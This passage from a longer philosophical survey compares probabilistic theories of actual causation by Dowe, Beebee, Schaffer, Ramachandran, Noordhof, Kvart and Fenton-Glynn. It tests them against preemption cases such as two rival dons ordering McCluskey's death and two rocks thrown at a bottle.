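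Corleone's order easily meets this requirement. If the path through Sonny were the only one, the order would raise the chance of McCluskey's death from 0 to 0.45. No comparable path runs from Barzini's order to the death. Light reflected from Turk's car may reach McCluskey, but it has no chance of killing him. Similarly, Suzy's rock hit the bottle and had a 0.5 chance of breaking it, while Billy's never reached it.

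Beebee objects that this method makes every thread causal. She starts from another of Dowe's examples, in which someone pushes an old lady out of the way of a bus and into the path of a falling brick, which kills her. The push made her death less likely. Dowe says that it began two paths, one that might kill her, through the brick, and one that might save her. The second path consists of things not happening, such as the bus not hitting her. Beebee points out that we can't remove this path by imagining the bus away, because the bus still would not hit her. Dowe needs a situation in which the bus could not have killed her, so that the push only exposes her to the brick.

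But one can do the same for the sprayed plant. If it would have died of, say, the leaf disease unless someone sprayed it, the spraying raises its chance of survival, so Dowe must say that the spraying caused the survival in the actual case too. Whenever an event lowers the chance of an outcome it is linked to, the outcome could have come about in some other way, and one can always imagine that other way blocked. The chance condition therefore excludes nothing. Barzini's order still doesn't count as a cause, because no thread that could kill McCluskey runs from it, but the weedkiller counts as one again.

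### Causing and hindering

Beebee's own theory denies that a cause can lower the chance of its effect. On her account, two events are causally related just when a causal process runs between them. The earlier event causes the later one if it raises the later one's chance, and hinders it if it lowers that chance. So spraying the plant hindered its survival, and the push hindered Edna's death. Beebee thinks people want to call the push a cause because the only alternative they see is to deny any connection between it and the death. She argues that once they can say the push hindered the death, they no longer feel pressure to say it caused it.

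This theory gives the right answers for the throws. Suzy's throw raised the chance of the shattering from 0.9 to 0.95 and a process ran from it to the shattering, while no process ran from Billy's. But Corleone's order lowered the chance of McCluskey's death from 0.81 to 0.531, so on Beebee's account Corleone hindered the death of a man whom his gunman shot on his instructions. Whether the order counts as a cause also depends on how dangerous Turk was. If Turk's chance of killing McCluskey, given the opportunity, had been 0.4, the order would have raised the chance of death from 0.4 to 0.49 and would have been a cause. With the other numbers unchanged, the order is a cause if Turk's chance was below one half and a hindrance if it was above.

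Dowe had made the same complaint about the bus. Suppose Edna has a 0.5 chance of dying if someone pushes her. Without the push, her chance would be 0.45 if the bus is going 36 miles an hour and 0.55 if it is going 38. The push is then a cause of her death by brick only if the bus is going slowly enough. Beebee replies that this confuses two questions. The bus's speed affects whether the push caused the death, but not whether a process runs from one to the other. She thinks the speed should matter to causation, since the leaf disease has the same kind of effect on our verdict about the plant.

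Beebee replies similarly to the charge that she makes causation intransitive. The push caused Edna to be on the pavement, which caused the brick to hit her, which caused her death, but the push did not cause her death. She holds that being linked by a process is transitive, but causing is not. She adds that this difference could not appear under determinism, because an event that lowers another's chance from 1 to 0 prevents it, so no hindered event ever occurs.

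The replies are persuasive in the plant case, where people already want to deny causation. They are less persuasive in the Corleone case, since nobody thinks we need to know how well Turk shoots to say whether Corleone had McCluskey killed.

### Double prevention and absences

Suppose a bodyguard would have knocked Sonny's arm as he fired, but a lookout trips the bodyguard first. Tripping him raises the chance that Sonny's shot kills McCluskey from 0.1 to 0.5, and it seems to be a cause of McCluskey's death. Philosophers call this double prevention, because the lookout prevented something that would have prevented the effect. Like Barzini, the lookout made the death more likely without any physical process running from his act to the death. A rule that excludes Barzini for this reason excludes the lookout too.

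Schaffer's doctoral thesis, *Causation and the Probabilities of Processes* (1999), sets this case beside three others.

| Case | Does a process link it to the effect? | Does it raise the effect's chance? | Is it a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempting cause | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mere trace | Yes | No | No |
| Double preventer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overlapping non-cause, such as Morgana's spell | No | Yes | No |

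A mere trace is linked to the effect by a process but did not cause it. The first two rows have the same answers in the middle columns but opposite verdicts, and so do the last two. Therefore, no rule that uses only those two answers can be right about all four rows, whether it requires both features or at least one.

Schaffer proposed in 2001 that a cause raises the probability of a process that in fact leads to the effect, even if it does not raise the probability of the effect itself.

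| Event | Process that led to the effect | Chance of that process with the event | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corleone's order | Sonny shoots and kills McCluskey | 0.45 | 0 |
| Barzini's order | Sonny shoots and kills McCluskey | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Suzy's throw | Her rock breaks the bottle | 0.5 | 0 |
| Billy's throw | Her rock breaks the bottle | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four answers are right, however unlikely Sonny is to obey. Barzini's order made it more likely that Turk would kill McCluskey, but that process was never completed. If neither gunman fires and McCluskey dies of a heart attack, neither order raised the chance of the process that killed him. The lookout counts as a cause because he raised the chance that Sonny would kill McCluskey from 0.09 to 0.45. If Barzini's order had made Sonny hurry and shoot better, it would also have been a cause, which seems correct.

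Schaffer's theory also handles absences better. In one of Lewis's examples, Fred sleeps when he should be taking precautions against fire. If the house burns down, no process runs from the precautions he did not take to the fire, but his failure to take them raised the probability of the process that burned the house. Lewis thought nobody could deny causation by omission, but he could not say how to fit it into his theory. If an omission is an event, it is a strangely disjunctive one, since Fred could have omitted the precautions by sleeping, loafing or chatting. If it is not an event, the theory needs a special counterfactual about what would have happened if Fred had taken precautions. Lewis also considered identifying the omission with Fred's nap, but the counterfactual must still suppose that Fred took the precautions, not merely that this nap did not occur.

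Dowe and Beebee accept the opposite conclusion. Dowe holds that a father who grabs a child out of the road does not, strictly speaking, cause the accident not to happen. To say that he prevented it is to say that something would have caused an accident if he had done nothing. Beebee argues that absences cause nothing. Their view makes it harder to use the process requirement as an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "cause", since people readily blame Fred for the fire and the lookout for the death.

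In *Causes and probability-raisers of processes*, Sungho Choi offers counterexamples to Schaffer's theory and concludes that its central idea, that the process depends on the cause even when the effect does not, is misdirected.

### Action at a distance

Lewis imagined a neuron that always fires a fixed time after another, with no connection between them and nothing happening in between. He thought this possible but too far-fetched to test a theory. Quasi-dependence counts the first firing as a cause even if there is a backup, because the second would depend on it in surroundings without one. Menzies's 1989 theory does not, because no events occur at the moments in between, and Dowe's does not, because no object carries anything across the gap. Beebee acknowledges that her requirement rules out causation across a gap in time, but sets the worry aside. Schaffer's thesis adds a requirement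 of continuity. If this means that something must be going on throughout the time between cause and effect, it would exclude a spell that Merlin casts in the morning and that takes effect at midnight.

One can reply that a theory of causation need only describe causes in a world like ours. That is a fair defence of Dowe, who starts from physics. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to say what the word "cause" means, because people understand the story about Merlin and agree about which spell worked.

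### Whether "process" already means causal process

Sonny's shot, the bullet's flight and the wound form a process that leads to McCluskey's death. Barzini's order, Turk's drive and the death also occur in sequence. If the only difference is that the events in the first series caused one another, then defining causation in terms of processes is circular.

Lewis and Menzies define the relevant processes by dependence and chance. This avoids circularity, but the same definitions count Billy's throw as a cause in some versions of the story. Dowe can define processes by conserved quantities, but he does not accept his own combined definition. He proposed it to show what someone who wants to combine processes with chance-raising should say, and he thinks that chance needs explaining in terms of causation. If he is right, the chance along a path cannot help to define a cause. Beebee relies on an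 intuitive notion of a causal process and leaves its definition to other work.

Schaffer's theory most needs a way to determine which events belong to a process, because the chances it relies on are all chances of particular processes. Listing the events in Sonny's process does not settle the question, because Turk's car was also near the parade. If the list includes the car, the chance of everything on it would have been almost zero without Barzini's order. The reason to leave the car out is that it did nothing to bring about the death. Similarly, spraying the plant made the process that led to its survival more likely if that process includes its recovery from the poison, but less likely if it includes only the normal growth of its roots.

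With Dowe's threads, the bullet would count as the cause of McCluskey's death and the car would not, since only the bullet carried momentum into his body. Schaffer could then count absences and double preventers as causes because they raise the chance of a physical thread, though they are not part of one. The theory would still miss what causes an event not to happen. If the bodyguard stays on his feet, knocks Sonny's arm aside and saves McCluskey, there is no death at which a thread could end.

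## Comparing chances with the rival events removed

Some philosophers have avoided the question of which events belong to a process by keeping Lewis's events and counterfactuals but changing what we suppose absent. If neither Corleone's order nor Turk's shot had occurred, nobody would have killed McCluskey, so the death depends on Corleone's order when we suppose Turk's shot absent. But the death also depends on Barzini's order when we suppose Corleone's absent. A theory of this kind needs a rule that allows the first comparison and forbids the second.

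### Minimal sets of events

Murali Ramachandran offered such a rule in 1997. A set of possible events is an M-set for e ("M" for "minimal") if it meets two conditions.

- If none of the events in the set had occurred, e would not have occurred.
- No smaller set made up of some of the same events meets the first condition.

An M-set may include events that never happened. An actual event c causes e if and only if two conditions hold. First, c belongs to an M-set for e. Second, no two M-sets for e differ only in that one contains c where the other contains one or more events that never happened.

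In the case of the two assassins, A's taking aim and B's taking aim form an M-set for the dictator's death, because he would have lived if neither had taken aim, but either assassin alone would have been enough to kill him. A's taking aim and B's shot, which never happened, form another M-set. The two sets differ only in that the second contains B's unfired shot instead of B's taking aim, so B's taking aim is not a cause. The same test does not exclude A's taking aim, because if we replaced it with an event that never happened, supposing the new set absent would remove only B's taking aim, and A would still shoot.

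The same reasoning works for late preemption, which Lewis's chains of dependence could not handle. Suzy's throw forms one M-set with Billy's throw and another with Billy's rock hitting the bottle. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so his throw is not a cause. If lightning and a match each suffice for a fire and neither process is cut off, every event in both processes occurs, and both count as causes.

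Ramachandran's definition does not mention probabilities, but he meant it to cover chancy causes too. Suppose someone turns the bomb's dial from twelve clicks down to three, and the counter registers five. Without the turn, the bomb might still have exploded, so the turn does not form an M-set on its own. But if neither the turn nor a twelfth click had occurred, the bomb would certainly not have exploded. The turn and the twelfth click therefore form an M-set, and the turn is a cause. A turn from four clicks to three is also a cause, although it changes the chance of an explosion too little to be one under Lewis's definition.

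The definition also gives the right result for the two orders, no matter how unlikely Sonny is to obey. Corleone's order forms one M-set with Barzini's order and another with Turk's shot, so the definition doesn't count Barzini's order as a cause. If McCluskey might also have had a fatal heart attack, both sets also include the heart attack.

This method requires a separate event to add to the set for every other way the effect might have come about. Bombarding an atom can make it much more likely to decay, though it might have decayed anyway. If it can decay without any prior event, then removing earlier events cannot guarantee that it would not have decayed, so the bombardment belongs to no M-set. One could add "the atom's decaying spontaneously" to the set, but this is a different event from the actual decay only if we tell decays apart by their causes.

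Switches cause a different problem. Suppose someone flips a switch that sends a train along the left-hand track instead of the right, and both tracks lead to the station. The flip and the train's being on the right-hand track form an M-set for the train's arrival, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival, though it seems to affect only the route. Andreas and Guenther (2022) list switches among the cases that trouble accounts of this kind. They propose dropping the test of dependence and instead removing from a model of the case the information about whether the effect occurs, then checking whether the effect follows from the cause.

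Ramachandran himself later turned to chances, in two chapters published in 2004. In *Indeterministic causation and varieties of chance-raising*, he tried to repair Lewis's account with Lewis's own apparatus, to see how far it would go, and did not claim that the result was free of counterexamples. In *A counterfactual analysis of indeterministic causation*, he introduced a new notion of "overall world chance", partly to allow for causes that come after their effects. Lewis's chances are hard to apply to such causes, because once an event has happened its chance is 1, and nothing later can raise it.

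### Noordhof's definition

Paul Noordhof worked on preemption with Ramachandran and Jonardon Ganeri in 1996. In 1998 he published objections to the M-set analysis in *Mind*, and Ramachandran replied in the same issue with *The M-set analysis of causation*. Noordhof's own theory, published in 1999, combines removing rival events with comparing chances.

Let Σ be a set of possible events that does not include c. The set may be empty. Then e Σ-depends on c if three conditions hold for some chances x and y.

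1. If c occurred and no event in Σ did, there would be a time t such that, just before t, the chance of e's occurring at t would be at least x.
2. If neither c nor any event in Σ occurred, then for every time t, the chance just before t of e's occurring at t would be at most y.
3. x is much greater than y.

Where c and e are distinct actual events, c causes e just when there is some Σ for which three further clauses hold.

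- **Dependence:** e Σ-depends on c.
- **Actual events:** Take Σ itself, or any larger set that contains it. If e depends on c relative to that set, then every event on which e depends relative to that set actually occurred.
- **Time:** e occurred at one of the times at which its chance was at least x.

The dependence clause deals with causes that a backup hides. It differs from Lewis's comparison both in what it removes and in when it measures the chance. Lewis takes the chance just after the cause, when the chance of McCluskey's death still includes the chance that Turk will kill him. Noordhof takes it just before the effect, when a process has either nearly finished or failed.

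The actual-events clause excludes the backup. The table applies the first two clauses to the two orders and to the version of the throws in which Suzy's rock has a 0.5 chance and Billy's has a 0.9 chance. Where earlier steps could have had either outcome, the table gives the average chance.

| Candidate | Removed event | Chance with candidate | Chance without | Does the effect then depend on an event that never happened? |
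|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corleone's order | Turk's shot | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Barzini's order | Corleone's order | 0.81 | 0 | Yes, Turk's shot |
| Suzy's throw | Billy's rock hitting | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Billy's throw | Suzy's throw | 0.9 | 0 | Yes, Billy's rock hitting |

The clause also covers sets larger than Σ because chances create a complication that does not arise under determinism. If Sonny is unlikely to obey, Barzini's order may greatly raise the chance of death with nothing removed, so it might count as a cause with Σ empty if the clause did not cover larger sets. But relative to the larger set containing only Corleone's order, the death depends on Barzini's order and on Turk's missing shot, so Barzini's order is not a cause.

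Noordhof had used a different example to justify the larger sets, but Sungho Choi argued that the example failed and that the clause did not need them. In *Sungho Choi and the 'actual events' clause* (2002), Noordhof conceded that the example failed but used another of Choi's cases to argue that the clause did need the larger sets. In a case with the same structure, Turk would have fired two bullets, each certain to kill. With Corleone's order removed, the death does not depend on either bullet, because the other would have been enough. Removing one bullet as well makes the death depend on the other, which never existed, so the clause excludes Barzini.

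Choi proposed instead to treat the two missing events as one compound event, on which the effect would depend. Noordhof replied that a compound of two bullets does not occur if just one of them is missing, and the other might still kill. The event "one bullet or the other" would avoid this problem, but some philosophers deny that such events exist. Noordhof preferred to keep his clause at the risk of "flirting with redundancy".

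The time clause matters when the backup process is missing only its result. Suppose Merlin's spell turns the prince into a frog at eleven, and Morgana's would have done so at midnight, with no events between casting and transformation in either case. Morgana's spell would have raised the chance of a transformation only at midnight, but the prince changed at eleven.

Unlike the process theories, this definition does not require a physical link between cause and effect, so it can count the lookout who trips the bodyguard as a cause of McCluskey's death if tripping him raises the chance of the death enough.

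### Where nothing is missing

If both spells would take effect at midnight, the time clause no longer helps. Under the law that the first spell of the day works, Merlin's spell is the cause. But without it, the transformation would depend on Morgana's spell, and no event is missing from her process, so her spell counts as a cause too. The M-set analysis gives the same answer. Lewis had this sort of case in mind when he described a "small industry" of solutions that assume every preempted process is cut off somewhere. He thought these solutions could not be general, however well they handle other cases.

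Schaffer's overlapping spells are also a problem for Noordhof's account. With Merlin's spell removed, Morgana's gives the prince a 0.5 chance of becoming a frog instead of none. Morgana's spell must have failed, because it would also have changed the queen, and she did not change. But Noordhof measures chances just before midnight, when the prince's chance is 0.5 whether or not the queen is about to change. The prince's transformation therefore does not depend on the queen's, and Morgana's spell satisfies every clause of the account.

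### The 2020 version

Ramachandran published four alleged counterexamples to the 1999 theory, and Noordhof (2000) answered them in the same journal in *Ramachandran's four counterexamples*. Noordhof (2020) defended a developed version of the theory at book length in *A variety of causes*. Its chapter *A Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* defines causation by comparing the mean chance of the effect with its mean background chance. A cause, independently of its competitors, makes the mean chance very much greater than the mean background chance when the effect occurred, through a complete chain of actual events.

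Averages are useful because the chance of an effect just before it occurs often varies across the worlds without the cause. Just before the bomb is due to explode, the counter has either registered enough clicks or it hasn't. The chance of an explosion would therefore be 1 in a few of the closest worlds without the turn and 0 in the rest, with an average of 0.5 per cent.

In a post about his book *A Variety of Causes*, Noordhof (2021) notes that causation is not transitive on his account. For example, in Hall's boulder case, the boulder causes a hiker to duck, and ducking causes him to walk on. But removing other events does not make his walking on depend on the boulder, because he would also walk on if no boulder were coming towards him.

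This result depends on Noordhof letting us hold fixed only that an event does not occur. Hitchcock, and Halpern and Pearl, let us hold fixed that an event does occur, as a reviewer of *A Variety of Causes* points out in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. If we could hold fixed that the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, his walking on would depend on the ducking, and so on the boulder that prompted it.

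The reviewer then argues against the theory from the restriction itself, using diagrams of neurons, but the boulder example makes the same point. Suppose a tree root holds the boulder in place. Without the root, the boulder would have rolled, and the hiker would have ducked and walked on. If we remove the ducking from the comparison, the hiker walks on with the root in place and is hit by the boulder without it, so the root counts as a cause of his walking on. The actual-events clause does not rule this out, because none of the missing events, such as the boulder's rolling, would have helped him to walk on. It is strange that preventing the boulder from rolling contributes to the hiker's progress when its rolling would have contributed nothing.

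Another of the reviewer's cases is less damaging. Suppose a form needs one signature and a clerk has signed it. A manager then changes the rule to require two signatures and adds her own. The form would have been approved without her, but if we remove both the clerk's signature and the rule change, approval depends on her signature. No event is missing, so she counts as a cause. The reviewer is inclined to disagree about neurons with this structure. In the office case, though, it seems quite natural to say that her signature helped to get the form approved, since by then it needed two.

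The reviewer also can't tell whether, on Noordhof's theory, an effect that depends on a distinct earlier event is always caused by it. In one diagram, the effect depends on a neuron's firing with nothing removed, but the empty set fails the actual-events clause, and the theory counts the firing as a cause only by using a different set. Noordhof also restricts which sets are suitable in cases where removing events would change when the effect could happen, but the reviewer is not sure of having understood this restriction.

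### Kvart and hindsight

Igal Kvart judges the cause in light of what happened after it, without supposing the rival events absent. His theory, which he set out most fully in 2004, uses conditional probabilities instead of counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* gives a slightly simplified version.

Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes it more often, so a woman who takes the pill may lower her overall risk. Given that she did not become pregnant, however, taking the pill raises her probability of thrombosis. Kvart calls an event like her not becoming pregnant an increaser. For two events c and e, an increaser happens after c and before e, and given the increaser and the state of the world just before c, e is more probable with c than without it. If c raises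 the probability of e without taking any later event into account, Kvart counts this as a trivial increaser.

An increaser is not enough for causation, because a further event may cancel the increase or turn it into a decrease, which Kvart calls neutralizing or reversing the increaser. On his definition, c causes e just when there is an increaser that no event neutralizes or reverses, ignoring events that c itself caused. He excludes those events because every step between a cause and its effect tends to cancel the cause's contribution. Once Sonny's bullet is in the air, for example, McCluskey's chance of dying no longer depends on whether Corleone gave the order.

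Corleone's order lowers the probability of death. But given that Turk did not shoot, the probability is 0.45 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.49, with the order and zero without it, so Turk's not shooting is an increaser. Sonny's shot would cancel the increase, but it does not count because Corleone's order caused it. Barzini's order raises the probability of death. But given Sonny's shot, which Barzini's order did not cause, the probability is 0.5 with or without that order. Barzini's order is therefore not a cause, however likely Sonny was to obey.

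Billy's throw is harder for Kvart's account, which considers only events before the effect. The best evidence that the throw was not a cause is that his rock never hit the bottle, but this was not settled until the bottle had broken. If the glass starts to crack a moment before it shatters, the crack can cancel Billy's contribution. But if the outcome is open until the shattering itself, nothing cancels it, and the account wrongly counts his throw as a cause. The account likewise fails in the overlapping spells case, because the queen's failure to change comes only at midnight.

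Glynn allows events that occur at the same time as the effect but excludes later ones, because admitting them would count some events as causes when they are not. Suppose a water main has a 0.02 chance of bursting and a levee an independent 0.01 chance, and either would flood the neighbourhood. The main bursts, the levee holds and the neighbourhood floods. Given the later flood, the probability that the levee held is 0.99 if the main burst and zero if it did not, but the burst main did not cause the levee to hold. Glynn's rule would admit the queen's failure to change, but not the later passage of Billy's rock.

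Kvart's definition also uses the word "caused", so it does not define causation in other terms, but it does provide a procedure that uses only probabilities. To find out whether c caused an event that cancels its contribution, one applies the same test to c and that event, and so on. If the procedure never ends, c counts as a cause. When a process has infinitely many stages, whether c is a cause may therefore depend on a test that nobody can complete.

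### Barker and chance without comparison

Stephen Barker argued in 2004 that chancy causation doesn't require chance-raising. He treats the bombarded atom as a case of preemption, in which the atom's tendency to decay by itself is the backup. Like Ramachandran in 1997, he wants one analysis for chancy and deterministic causes, but he builds it on Lewis's quasi-dependence. Roughly, c caused e if both occurred and, had c not occurred, a disposition to a causal path ending in e would not have been manifested in the circumstances.

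Corleone's order passes Barker's test because it set off a disposition that Sonny's shot then manifested, and no comparison with Turk is needed. Barzini's order fails because the path through Turk was never completed. Barker also intends his theory to handle trumping and, like Noordhof, denies that causation is transitive.

The analysis is weakest in the atom example. Treating spontaneous decay as a preempted backup assumes that the decay came from the bombardment and not from the atom's own tendency. This assumption has a basis if the two kinds of decay leave different products, but if they are exactly alike, its truth would be a hidden fact of the kind that Lewis refused to accept. The rough statement also mentions a causal path, so the analysis explains causation only if Barker can say what a causal path is without appealing to causation.

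### Reasons for the extra clauses

Noordhof claims that his definition has a simple motivation apart from the difficult cases. Removing competitors does have one, since anyone testing a drug's effect will first take the patient off other drugs. But such a test shows what the drug can do, not what it did on a given occasion. Similarly, removing Suzy's throw shows only that Billy's throw can break a bottle. The definition therefore relies on its actual-events clause to separate what an event did from what it could have done.

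That clause is well justified, because an event cannot produce an effect by a route that was never completed. But the clause tests for this only indirectly, by checking for a missing event, and Morgana's chancy spell failed with no event missing. The provision for larger sets and the restriction to suitable ones are less well justified, since Noordhof introduced them to deal with particular arrangements of backups. The rule that one may remove events but not add them also seems to lack an independent reason. Such a reason should explain why the root that stops the boulder causes the hiker to walk on, while the boulder does not.

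## Holding the backup fixed in a probabilistic causal model

Noordhof's theory lets us suppose that a rival event did not happen, but never that some further event did. In a causal model, by contrast, we can set any variable to any of its values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal models are now the most popular way to spell out how causation relates to counterfactuals. In the deterministic version of the two-orders case, Hitchcock, like Halpern and Pearl, held fixed that Turk did not shoot and asked whether McCluskey would have died without Corleone's order. Fenton-Glynn also holds Turk's inaction fixed, but asks how likely the death would have been without the order.

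### From equations to chances

A probabilistic causal model consists of a set of variables, a probability distribution over their values, and a function written do(·). The function takes any intervention that sets some of the variables and returns the distribution that would result. For example, the model of the two orders replaces the equation S = C with a 0.9 chance that Sonny shoots after do(C = 1) and almost no chance after do(C = 0).

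The expression P(D = 1 | do(C = 0)) is the probability that McCluskey dies if an intervention stops Corleone's order. Despite the upright bar, it is not a conditional probability. In the earlier table of 1,000 days, storms followed on 58 per cent of the days when the barometer fell. If someone pushed the needle down every day, storms would follow on 24 per cent of days, the same as if someone held the needle up. Similarly, learning that Turk did not shoot raises the probability that Sonny did from 0.9 to 0.99, since Sonny's shot is the most likely explanation, but locking Turk in a cellar leaves it at 0.9.

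A model is apt only if, for every intervention, its probability function returns the objective chances that would result. Other important conditions concern the choice of variables.

### Raising the chance and keeping it raised

Fenton-Glynn replaces both parts of Halpern and Pearl's main condition with comparisons of chances. In a given model with given background conditions, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

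- PC1: X = x and φ are both true.
- PC2: The variables that depend on others in the model divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W. For some values x′ of X and w′ of W, let the no-cause level p₀ be P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w′)). Then (a) P(φ | do(X = x, W = w′)) is above p₀, and (b) the chance stays above p₀ if, besides setting X to x and W to w′, one sets any selection of the variables in Z to their actual values.
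- PC3: X is minimal, so that it contains nothing irrelevant to these probabilities.

Condition (a) requires the cause to raise the chance of the effect while the variables in W stay fixed. Condition (b) requires the chance to remain above the no-cause level when any of the variables between cause and effect are set to their actual values. If the laws are deterministic, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so one exceeds another only when the first is 1 and the second is 0. PC2 is then equivalent to Halpern and Pearl's 2001 condition.

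To test whether Corleone's order was a cause of McCluskey's death, we hold fixed that Barzini gave his order and Turk did not shoot. McCluskey's chance of dying is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with Corleone's order and about 0 without it, so (a) holds. If we also include the fact that Sonny shot, the chance with the order becomes 0.5, which is still higher than the chance without it, so (b) holds and Corleone's order is a cause.

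Barzini's order makes a comparable difference if we suppose that Sonny did not shoot. McCluskey's chance of dying is then 0.81 with the order and about 0 without it. But Turk did not shoot, and once we add that, the chance with the order falls to about 0, so condition (b) fails. The condition also fails if we hold nothing fixed, because stopping Turk lowers the chance with the order from 0.531 to 0.45, the same as without the order. If we move Turk's shot into W, the order makes no difference.

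None of this depends on how obedient Sonny is. When his chance of shooting was 0.1, Barzini's order raised the chance of death from 0.05 to 0.779, and Lewis's definition counted it as a cause. Stopping Turk brings the chance back to 0.05, so Fenton-Glynn's definition does not count the order as a cause, however much it raised the chance of death, because the backup process was cut off.

The two throws work in the same way if the model has variables for the rocks' hitting the bottle. Suppose that a rock breaks the bottle if it hits, that Suzy's has a 0.5 chance of hitting, and that Billy's has a 0.9 chance if the bottle is still there. If we hold fixed that Billy threw and his rock did not hit, Suzy's throw raises the chance of shattering from 0 to 0.5, and adding that her rock hit raises it to 1. If we instead hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, Billy's throw raises the chance from 0 to 0.9,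 but adding that his rock never hit returns it to 0. Lewis's chains failed in this case, and Menzies's and Kvart's accounts got it wrong when the outcome stayed open until the bottle broke.

In the deterministic version, Collins found it a little weird to suppose that Billy's accurate throw reaches an intact bottle and fails to hit it. The supposition is easier to accept in the probabilistic version, since Billy's rock already had a 0.1 chance of missing.

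### Resetting values or resetting chances

Under determinism, once Corleone gave the order, Sonny's variable was bound to take the value it actually had. In a probabilistic model, it could have taken a different value. Sonny actually shot, but the order gave him only a 0.9 chance of shooting. Fenton-Glynn's condition (b) uses the actual value, whereas Twardy and Korb (2011), in *Actual causation by probabilistic active paths*, use his chance of shooting. They call setting the probabilities of a variable's values without choosing a value a soft intervention.

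Their definition, as Fenton-Glynn restates it, has three main requirements.

- With W held at w′, changing X from x′ to x changes the probability of the effect, in either direction.
- With X at x, moving W from its actual values to w′ leaves the probability of the effect as it was.
- With X at x and W at w′, take any variables along the way and give them the probabilities they would have had if one had only set X to x. The probability of the effect stays the same.

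These requirements handle the original case. Corleone's order meets them when we hold Turk's inaction fixed. To make Barzini's order matter, we have to suppose that Sonny did not shoot, but that changes the chance of death from 0.5 to 0.81, which violates the second requirement.

The accounts disagree when a process fizzles. Suppose that neither gunman shoots and McCluskey dies of an unrelated heart attack. With Turk's inaction held fixed, Corleone's order still raises the probability of McCluskey's death from 0 to 0.45. The second requirement holds automatically because Turk did not in fact shoot. The third requires giving Sonny a 0.9 chance of shooting, which he already has. Corleone's order therefore meets the requirements, although Sonny never fired.

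Suppose that Sonny does not shoot, and Turk shoots and kills McCluskey. With Sonny's inaction held fixed, Barzini's order raises the chance of death from 0 to 0.81. But if only Barzini's order had been set, without fixing what Sonny does, Turk's chance of shooting would have been 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Resetting his chance to that figure lowers the chance of death to 0.081, so the third requirement fails. Barzini's order therefore does not count as a cause of McCluskey's death, even though Barzini sent the gunman who killed him.

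On Fenton-Glynn's definition, the only chance that changes from one history to another is the one that uses the gunman's actual behaviour.

| What happened | Order tested | Held fixed | Chance of death without the order | With the order | With the order and what that don's gunman did | Cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonny killed McCluskey | Corleone's | Turk does not shoot | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Yes |
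| Sonny killed McCluskey | Barzini's | Sonny does not shoot | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | No |
| Neither shot | Corleone's | Turk does not shoot | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | No |
| Neither shot | Barzini's | Sonny does not shoot | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | No |
| Turk killed McCluskey | Corleone's | Turk does not shoot | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | No |
| Turk killed McCluskey | Barzini's | Sonny does not shoot | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | Yes |

All six answers are right.

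Twardy and Korb could reply that they were analysing causal relevance, which includes events that lower the chance of an effect. In their version of the boulder case, a hiker who ducks is certain to survive if no boulder falls and has a 0.8 chance if one does. They count the falling boulder as an actual cause of the hiker's survival, citing the phrase "survived despite the boulder" as evidence. But Fenton-Glynn points out that even causal relevance is supposed to require a completed process, and the process from Corleone's order stopped when Sonny did not shoot. Twardy, Korb and colleagues had already conceded in *Token causation by probabilistic active paths* (2005) that an earlier version of the theory fails on some published counterexamples because it does not explicitly take causal processes into account.

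Twardy and Korb raise another difficulty for both accounts. Suppose two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and the machine has a 0.1 chance of miscounting each vote. Given the second vote, the first raises the measure's chance of passing from 0.9 to 0.99. With ten voters, each vote raises the chance by less than a billionth. Twardy and Korb allow a tolerance, so that tiny changes count as none, but one can usually suppose that enough of the other votes were not cast for the vote in question to make a larger difference. They conclude that a yes-or-no notion of actual cause needs a measure of causal strength alongside it.

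Fenton-Glynn's definition sets no minimum for how much a cause must raise the probability of its effect, so it counts every vote as a cause, along with a passer-by whose shadow improved Sonny's aim by one part in a billion. Lewis avoided such results by requiring that the effect's chance would have been "much" lower without the cause, but he then had to rely on the same vague word to exclude Barzini. Fenton-Glynn excludes Barzini by other means, so he could add a threshold just to exclude negligible influences.

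### An earlier analysis without interventions

Fenton-Glynn had tried in 2011, under the name Luke Glynn, to get similar results from conditional probabilities, without making the verdict relative to a model. Glynn holds the history before the cause fixed and conditions on facts that actually obtained. The cause c has a positive component effect on e if c makes e more probable given some set of such facts, none later than e. The facts must be reasonably natural. Otherwise one could always condition on the fact that either c did not occur or e did, and any event would seem to promote any other.

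A failure set neutralizes a positive component effect of c on e. It is a set of facts that meets two conditions. First, given these facts, c no longer makes e more probable, whatever further facts one adds. Second, for each fact in the set, either c has no positive component effect on it or it has none on e. The second condition distinguishes a broken causal link from an intact one. It is needed because Sonny's shot also makes Corleone's order irrelevant to the death once we take the shot into account. An event c causes e if c has a positive component effect on e and there is no failure set.

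Corleone's order has a positive component effect, given that Turk did not shoot. Barzini's order is harder to handle here than with interventions. Given that Turk did not shoot, the probability of death is 0.49 with Barzini's order and 0.45 without it. The order still seems to make death more likely because, if Turk was on his way, his failure to shoot is evidence that Sonny did. One has to condition on Sonny's shot, which makes the probability 0.5 with or without the order. Barzini's order did nothing to promote Sonny's shot, so the shot forms a failure set.

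Using facts as evidence helps in Schaffer's case of the overlapping spells. The queen's failure to change is evidence that Morgana's spell did not work. Given that fact, Morgana's spell does not raise the probability that the prince changes, so the 2011 analysis correctly denies that it caused the change. Hitchcock had noticed that some mark reveals the real cause in each such case, but he doubted that the marks had enough in common to build a theory on. Glynn answers that they all belong to failure sets.

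The later definition gives the wrong result here if the model contains only the two spells and the three people. If Merlin casts no spell, Morgana's spell raises the prince's chance of changing from 0 to 0.5, and an intervention that keeps the queen human leaves that chance at 0.5. So (a) and (b) hold, and Morgana's spell counts as a cause. A variable for whether her spell works would fix this. But if "works" just means that the prince and the queen change, the variable is logically tied to the variables for their changes, which Fenton-Glynn does not allow. If it means something more, the variable stands for an extra event between the spell and the change, and Schaffer stipulated that there are no such events.

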